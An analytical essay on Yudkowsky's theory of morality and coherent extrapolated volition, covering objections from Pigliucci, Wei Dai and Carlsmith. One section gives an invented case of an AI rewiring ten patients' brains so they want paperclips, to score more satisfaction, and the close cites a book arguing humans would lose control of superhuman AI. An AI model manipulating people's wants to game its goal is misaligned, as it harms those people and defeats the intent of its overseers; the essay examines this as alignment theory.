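The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, agreed with Yudkowsky about the pie but denied that morality is logic "all the way down". Logic needs axioms, and we can't learn from either logic or physics that life is better than paperclips. He argued that human nature supplies the axioms through contingent facts (facts that could have been otherwise).

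How much this damages the theory depends on the role these facts play. If they only explain why humans reason from these axioms and not others, Yudkowsky can agree. A reader suggested this, and Pigliucci replied that Yudkowsky could not coherently agree. But he can if the facts determine what "right" refers to and are not premises in moral arguments. If they are premises, then changing human nature could change what is right, and the murder pill might make murder acceptable. Pigliucci seems not to want this conclusion, since he agrees that no tweak to the physical universe could make it right to slaughter babies, and a change in human nature would be a change in the physical universe.

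Wei Dai, a programmer and regular contributor to LessWrong, raised a different objection in *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012). Once mathematicians have checked a proof in a consistent system, they need not worry that someone will prove the opposite. But people constantly overturn one moral argument with another. For all we know, their conclusions depend on their mood or the order in which they hear the arguments, and someone thinking about fairness may just be wandering from one view to the next.

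Yudkowsky replied that he did not claim to derive moral conclusions from axioms. He appeals to unstated reasons that he hopes other people share, and claims only that a precise description of those reasons exists. Wei Dai thought this claim was either too weak, because an algorithm could describe any kind of thinking, including literary criticism, or too strong, because nobody has shown that our moral reasons form a consistent system. Another reader compared humanity to the Pythagoreans, who reasoned carelessly about numbers and split into camps over irrational ones, even though arithmetic was a definite subject. The comparison holds only if morality is also a definite subject, which Wei Dai was questioning.

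His doubt is arguably a more serious problem for Yudkowsky's theory than the charge of relativism. Relativists can still say that each standard gives an answer. But if the order of the arguments affects what a person concludes, as Yudkowsky had conceded it might, there may be no single computation that the person's "right" refers to.

### How the standard depends on the speaker

Yudkowsky states the theory most exactly in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, where he writes that rightness, for a given person at a given time, is a "logical constant". It does not depend counterfactually on the state of the person's brain, but it "must be analytically identified with the extrapolated volition of that brain". A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better.

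An example in Arbital shows why this need not be a contradiction. Suppose a superintelligence works out how many grains of sand you would think were on a beach if you knew everything it knew. You could learn the number of grains from its answer, but a pill that changed your beliefs would not add any sand. In the same way, someone could use an accurate model of your present mind to find out whether it is right to eat cows, even though altering your mind would not change the answer. The comparison explains the pill well, but it leaves out an important difference between sand and rightness. Other people could count the same sand and get the same number, but two speakers might mean different computations by "right", because each speaker's own mind determines which computation the word names.

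The answer to whether Yudkowsky is a relativist therefore depends on which view the word describes:

| What a relativist might hold | Does Yudkowsky hold it? |
|---|---|
| Changing what people approve of changes what is right | No. Murder stays wrong after everyone takes the pill |
| We should judge people by their own standards | No. A Pebblesorter who leaves a child to die does the wrong thing |
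| What "right" names depends on who is speaking | Yes. It depends on the speaker's extrapolated volition |
| The same claim can be true for one judge and false for another | No. Speakers with different standards make different claims |

The view in the third row resembles contextualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contextualists think the content of a moral sentence varies with its context, as the content of "I am hungry" does. Some philosophers distinguish this from relativism, but it is roughly what Yudkowsky's critics had in mind. Yudkowsky does not hold the view his essay attacks, but his critics were right that his theory gives the speaker's mind a special role.

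That role is also more individual than the essay suggests. "No License To Be Human" contrasts humans with Pebblesorters as if each species had one standard, whereas the Arbital sentence ties rightness to one person at one moment. This matters among humans only if their extrapolated volitions differ. In that case, one person could say that an act is right, another could say that it isn't, and both statements could be true.

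## Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky worked out his theory of morality while thinking about what he called Friendly AI, a very powerful AI with reliably good effects. In 2004, four years before "No License To Be Human", he proposed that such an AI should act on what humans would want if they knew more and had thought longer, wherever they would agree. Basing an AI's goal on human minds in this way seems to conflict with the essay's claim that humans favoring an act never makes it right.

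Yudkowsky can answer that we learn what is right by studying human minds, but that human minds don't make it right. Suppose an engineer wants to build a machine that picks out prime numbers, but can learn what primes are only by studying the Pebblesorters. Her program would test each number by dividing it by smaller ones. It wouldn't mention Pebblesorters, and its answers would stay the same if they all stopped sorting pebbles. To write it, she would have to work out which heaps the Pebblesorters would accept after trying every way of arranging the pebbles, because if she had simply copied their opinions in Biko's day, her machine would have accepted 91.

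During the 2010 dispute on LessWrong, a commenter described the moral case similarly, saying that an AI that contains the moral standard can apply it without referring to humans, even though its programmers had to look at their own brains to decide what to program.

Yudkowsky (2004) gave a similar reason in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* to a reader who worried that a majority might override an inalienable right. He replied that the AI would have to ask the people who perceive the right, because the right "isn't recorded anywhere else an FAI can find it". He similarly told people who think other humans are too rotten to consult that they must be comparing those humans with something better, and that their idea of something better also came from a human brain.

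This removes the apparent contradiction with the essay. But once the engineer has noticed the pattern in the heaps, she can state it and check it without consulting any Pebblesorters. Nobody can state the human standard, so an AI's designers could check what they had extracted only against more human judgments.

### From Fred's diamond to humanity's wishes

Yudkowsky calls his proposal coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. He introduces it with the example of Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B, so handing him box A would not help him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

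Missing facts are only one reason why people ask for things they wouldn't want on reflection. In an example from Arbital, a man wants to outlaw green shoes and believes his motives are good. If he could read a printout of his own emotions, he would see much bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. In the 2004 paper, Fred wants to kill Steve and says this would protect other people. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because the person Fred wishes he were would be horrified by it.

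An AI following CEV would extrapolate everyone's volition, including how people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together", and would act where the results agreed. It should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, since nearly everyone would presumably still want to avoid that, but it should not interfere with pizza toppings, which people might never agree about.

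Agreement depends on how strong and settled people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, settled preference among 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one among 60%. He also wanted stopping the AI to be easier than directing it. In his example, there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's volition turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, he thought the attempt should fail visibly and safely, for example by the AI shutting down.

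Two days after writing most of the paper on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky declared in it that it was already obsolete. LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* presents this as his view of CEV in general, but his change was narrower. He had confused a first procedure for asking what humanity wants with a description of a pleasant world. His rules for balancing agreement against opposition belonged mainly to the pleasant world. In the first procedure, they might force so many compromises that people could never replace the procedure with something better. He kept the idea of asking what humanity would want, and Arbital still defends it.

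Arbital also warns against trying CEV with the first very powerful AI. An AI carrying out CEV would have an open-ended mission, and even a phrase like "know more" hides difficult questions about value. Arbital recommends first building an AI that gets humanity out of immediate danger by carrying out some limited task. People could agree in advance to attempt CEV afterward.

### An AI that changes what people want

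An invented example shows why the standard has to stay fixed. Ten patients want a cure for the same disease. An AI can treat them, which will cure seven, or it can alter their brains so that all ten stop caring about the disease and want a paperclip, then give each of them one.

| Plan | Patients who have what they want afterward | Patients who have what they wanted at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the disease | 7 | 7 |
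| Alter the patients' wants | 10 | 0 |

If the AI's goal is to satisfy whatever people want at the time, it will alter their brains, because doing so produces more satisfaction (10 rather than 7). The altered people will even say they are content. If its goal depends on what people wanted before it acted, altering them does not help it meet that goal. The murder pill case involves the same difference, between Right(person, act) and Right(act), except that here the AI has a motive to change what people want.

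CEV starts from the patients as they were, but it doesn't lock in their original requests. If two of them had asked for a drug that doesn't work on their form of the disease, CEV would ask what they would want if they knew which drug worked. Asking what people would want if they knew more is also how CEV is supposed to allow for moral progress. In Arbital's example, the ancient Greeks program a superintelligence with their own values and fill the future with glorious deaths in battle. If they had told it to work out what they would want after learning more and hearing more arguments, they might not have ruined the future for everyone who came later.

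Another loophole is the order in which the patients hear arguments. Suppose they would still want a cure after hearing certain arguments in one order, but would settle for a paperclip after hearing them in another. An AI that could choose the order could reach 10 again without touching anyone's brain. The designers therefore have to fix the method of extrapolation as well as the people it starts from, and for that they need some view about which changes of mind are improvements.

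### A meaning for "right", or a fair settlement?

The claim that "right" means whatever CEV would recommend is easily confused with the claim that CEV is a fair goal for an AI, one that people who disagree about morality could settle on.

Yudkowsky's theory ties rightness to the extrapolated volition of the person speaking, whereas CEV combines everyone's, so he does not simply equate what is right with what CEV would output. In 2004 he wrote that he would take the answer he would reach with more knowledge and thought "and call it the right answer". But he wrote that a CEV "has no moral authority", and that he would have no obligation to change his mind if it disagreed with him. He would refuse to help people do some things even if their extrapolated volitions all agreed on them. He described implementing CEV as an attempt "not to be a jerk".

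Most of Arbital's arguments are also about fairness. In one, two scientists disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither will accept an AI with the other's number built in, and averaging the two numbers would satisfy neither of them. But both might accept an AI that weighs the evidence by rules they share, since each expects it to confirm his number. Likewise, if Alice wants an AI to follow her extrapolated volition and Bob wants it to follow his, neither can give Carol much reason to agree, since she would rather it followed hers. Extrapolating everyone's volition is the obvious option for them all to agree on.

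In a harsher version from the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and feared getting it wrong. Telling them to adopt his values would be as useless as their telling him to adopt theirs. But they might accept the advice to extrapolate their own views and include the rest of the world, so he thinks he should follow it too. This is a good argument that CEV is less partisan than the alternatives, but it doesn't show that the outcome would be right. The programmers would accept the advice partly because they expected everyone to end up Muslim.

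Arbital discusses a case in which what CEV recommends could differ from what is right. In this case, 90% of people, even after full reflection, would happily let anyone create artificial people and hurt them. The other 10% would object strongly, but not strongly enough to outweigh what the majority gained. CEV would then permit something that, on Yudkowsky's theory, the minority could correctly call wrong. If "right" meant what CEV recommends, the minority would be mistaken.

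The suggested remedy is to extrapolate the project's contributors separately and let them accept or reject the result as a whole. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's minds that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that too, the AI would shut down. This might prevent a disaster, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, which weakens the claim to fairness.

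It is also unclear who should count. A commenter on the Arbital page noted that one person might propose equal weight for everyone alive, another might include every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, and a rich person might prefer weights based on present influence. Others might include the dead or future generations. Arbital's case for the living is partly that they are the simplest group to agree on and that the dead won't object. This suggests the living could avoid a fight, but it doesn't show that leaving out the dead is just. Equal weighting may not even avoid a fight, because, as the commenter noted, it would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

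### How much would people agree?

CEV can do much only if people's extrapolated volitions overlap a good deal. Yudkowsky expects this mainly because of what he calls the psychological unity of humankind. The usual biological argument for such unity is that complicated organs, including those in the brain, need many genes working together. If an organ needed ten genes and half the population carried each of them independently, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Natural selection is therefore unlikely to produce such an organ unless nearly everyone has nearly all the genes for it. This is a decent reason to think humans share the machinery behind emotions such as sympathy and anger. But people can share this machinery and still differ in how strongly each part of it affects them, just as they have the same kind of eyes but different eyesight. It also doesn't follow that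 they would reach the same conclusions after long reflection.

Yudkowsky adds that many moral disputes depend on mistakes of fact or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would remove. He also expects goodwill to add up and hatred to cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so the two men's wishes agree. This helps only if enough people wish others well. In the same paper he worries that perhaps only 20% of people care about being nice, and he calls his own contrary impression "worthless reasoning".

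The order in which people hear arguments is a problem here too. In the comments on *The Meaning of Right*, Marcello asked what to do if even one person's values had several stable endpoints, or none. Yudkowsky answered that the name means the AI "should only act on the coherent parts" and keep options open elsewhere, not that it assumes coherence. LessWrong quotes this answer in its entry on CEV.

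That is a sensible rule for an AI, but it doesn't answer the worry that, without coherence, "right" refers to nothing. An AI that finds no coherent answer can do nothing, but a woman deciding whether to leave her husband has to choose, and she may still want to know what is right. Wei Dai argued in a later discussion that "right" should still mean something even without coherence. Another comment in the thread argued that a satisfactory theory must do at least as well as our present, unextrapolated preferences, and that the answer "nothing" does worse than they do.

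Arbital responds to the incoherence objection by arguing that people can obviously be helped, at least by giving starving people pizza with a topping they like. If a method of extrapolation finds no agreement at all, it argues, the designers have probably chosen a silly method. This is persuasive for simple cases like feeding the starving, but it relies on our ordinary idea of help to decide which methods are silly. It therefore supports CEV as a practical goal but doesn't answer Dai's point about meaning.

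Dai had suggested to Marcello's critics that even if people's views converged after they heard every possible argument, they might converge on something accidental and horrifying, such as voluntary extinction. Evolution never prepared human minds to hear every possible argument. Yudkowsky would then have to either call extinction right or reject the result as a faulty extrapolation. Rejecting it would mean judging the method by his present standards, and it would be hard to say when he should stop overruling it.

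### Whether anyone should let him build it

Another commenter on *The Meaning of Right*, using the name Unknown, argued from the theory that the computation in Yudkowsky's head is too complicated to exactly match anyone else's. Unknown concluded that Yudkowsky's morality is immoral by everyone else's standards, and that since he would be obliged to build an AI that follows it, everyone else is obliged to stop him.

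Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't do something that awful just because morality obliged him to, and that he could "be nice in defiance of morality itself". He admitted that this really meant he disagreed with Unknown about what he was obliged to do. He invited Unknown to find an account of moral obligation that doesn't automatically require people to take over the world, and hinted that it should be more complicated than maximizing paperclips.

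The joke contains a serious answer to Unknown's argument, which assumes that each person's standard requires imposing that standard on everyone else. If most people's standards include some concern for fairness and compromise, they can differ in detail and still favor an AI that takes everyone into account. Unknown later accepted something like this, and thought people's moralities might even turn out to be the same once their terms favoring compromise were included. The answer depends on people caring enough about compromise, which is again a claim about what humans are like.

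The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, raised the same worry using Yudkowsky's own views about AI. Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile, so that a future lacking even one important part of human values might be worth almost nothing. For example, an AI that didn't care about boredom might repeat a single perfect experience forever. One explanation is that two goals can agree in ordinary situations but diverge when either is pursued to an extreme. But this explanation isn't specific to AI, and humans differ from one another too. Carlsmith has friends who would be content to repeat a perfect experience forever, or to live blissfully inside a simulation. If they still thought so on reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards their ideal futures might be little better than a universe full of paperclips.

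One could reply that humans would converge if they reflected long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". In an accompanying essay, "Deep atheism and AI risk", he describes Yudkowsky as trusting neither nature nor intelligence to produce good outcomes, while keeping some trust in human hearts. This raises the question of why Yudkowsky should trust other people's hearts, or even his own heart at any other moment. Carlsmith neither recommends such extreme suspicion nor attributes it to Yudkowsky. He expects that a great many people would create futures far better than paperclips, and he suggests that if small differences between humans aren't disastrous, small differences between humans and AIs may be less dangerous than talk of fragile value implies.

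CEV avoids part of this criticism because it doesn't put any one person in charge and is supposed to act only where people agree. Carlsmith's friends and Yudkowsky could disagree about the ideal future and still want the AI to cure diseases. But the more people's reflective values diverge, the less the AI can do for them. If the differences are small enough for CEV to do a great deal, Yudkowsky has to explain why similarly small errors in an AI's values would be fatal.

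By 2023, Yudkowsky had become warier about how to combine people's wishes. Arbital had proposed a scheme by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which everyone's views bargain as if in a parliament. In the original version, if the bargaining fails, a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives enormous power to people who would truly want others to suffer. Suppose they make up 1% of the population and would create a hell 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, the expected value of the random choice is at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is worse than an empty universe. The 1% could therefore demand all the world's resources in return for not creating hell. In a signed note, Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out starting from a random dictator. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including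 himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV, and that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't try.

The page with that note, his latest dated statement on CEV, was last updated on 19 August 2023. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deals with a more immediate problem. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI, humans will by default lose control of it. Closer to the 2008 essay is an online supplement to the book, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares write that their love for friends and neighbors does not feel so different from the love they would have for strange minds that humanity might build or meet among the stars.
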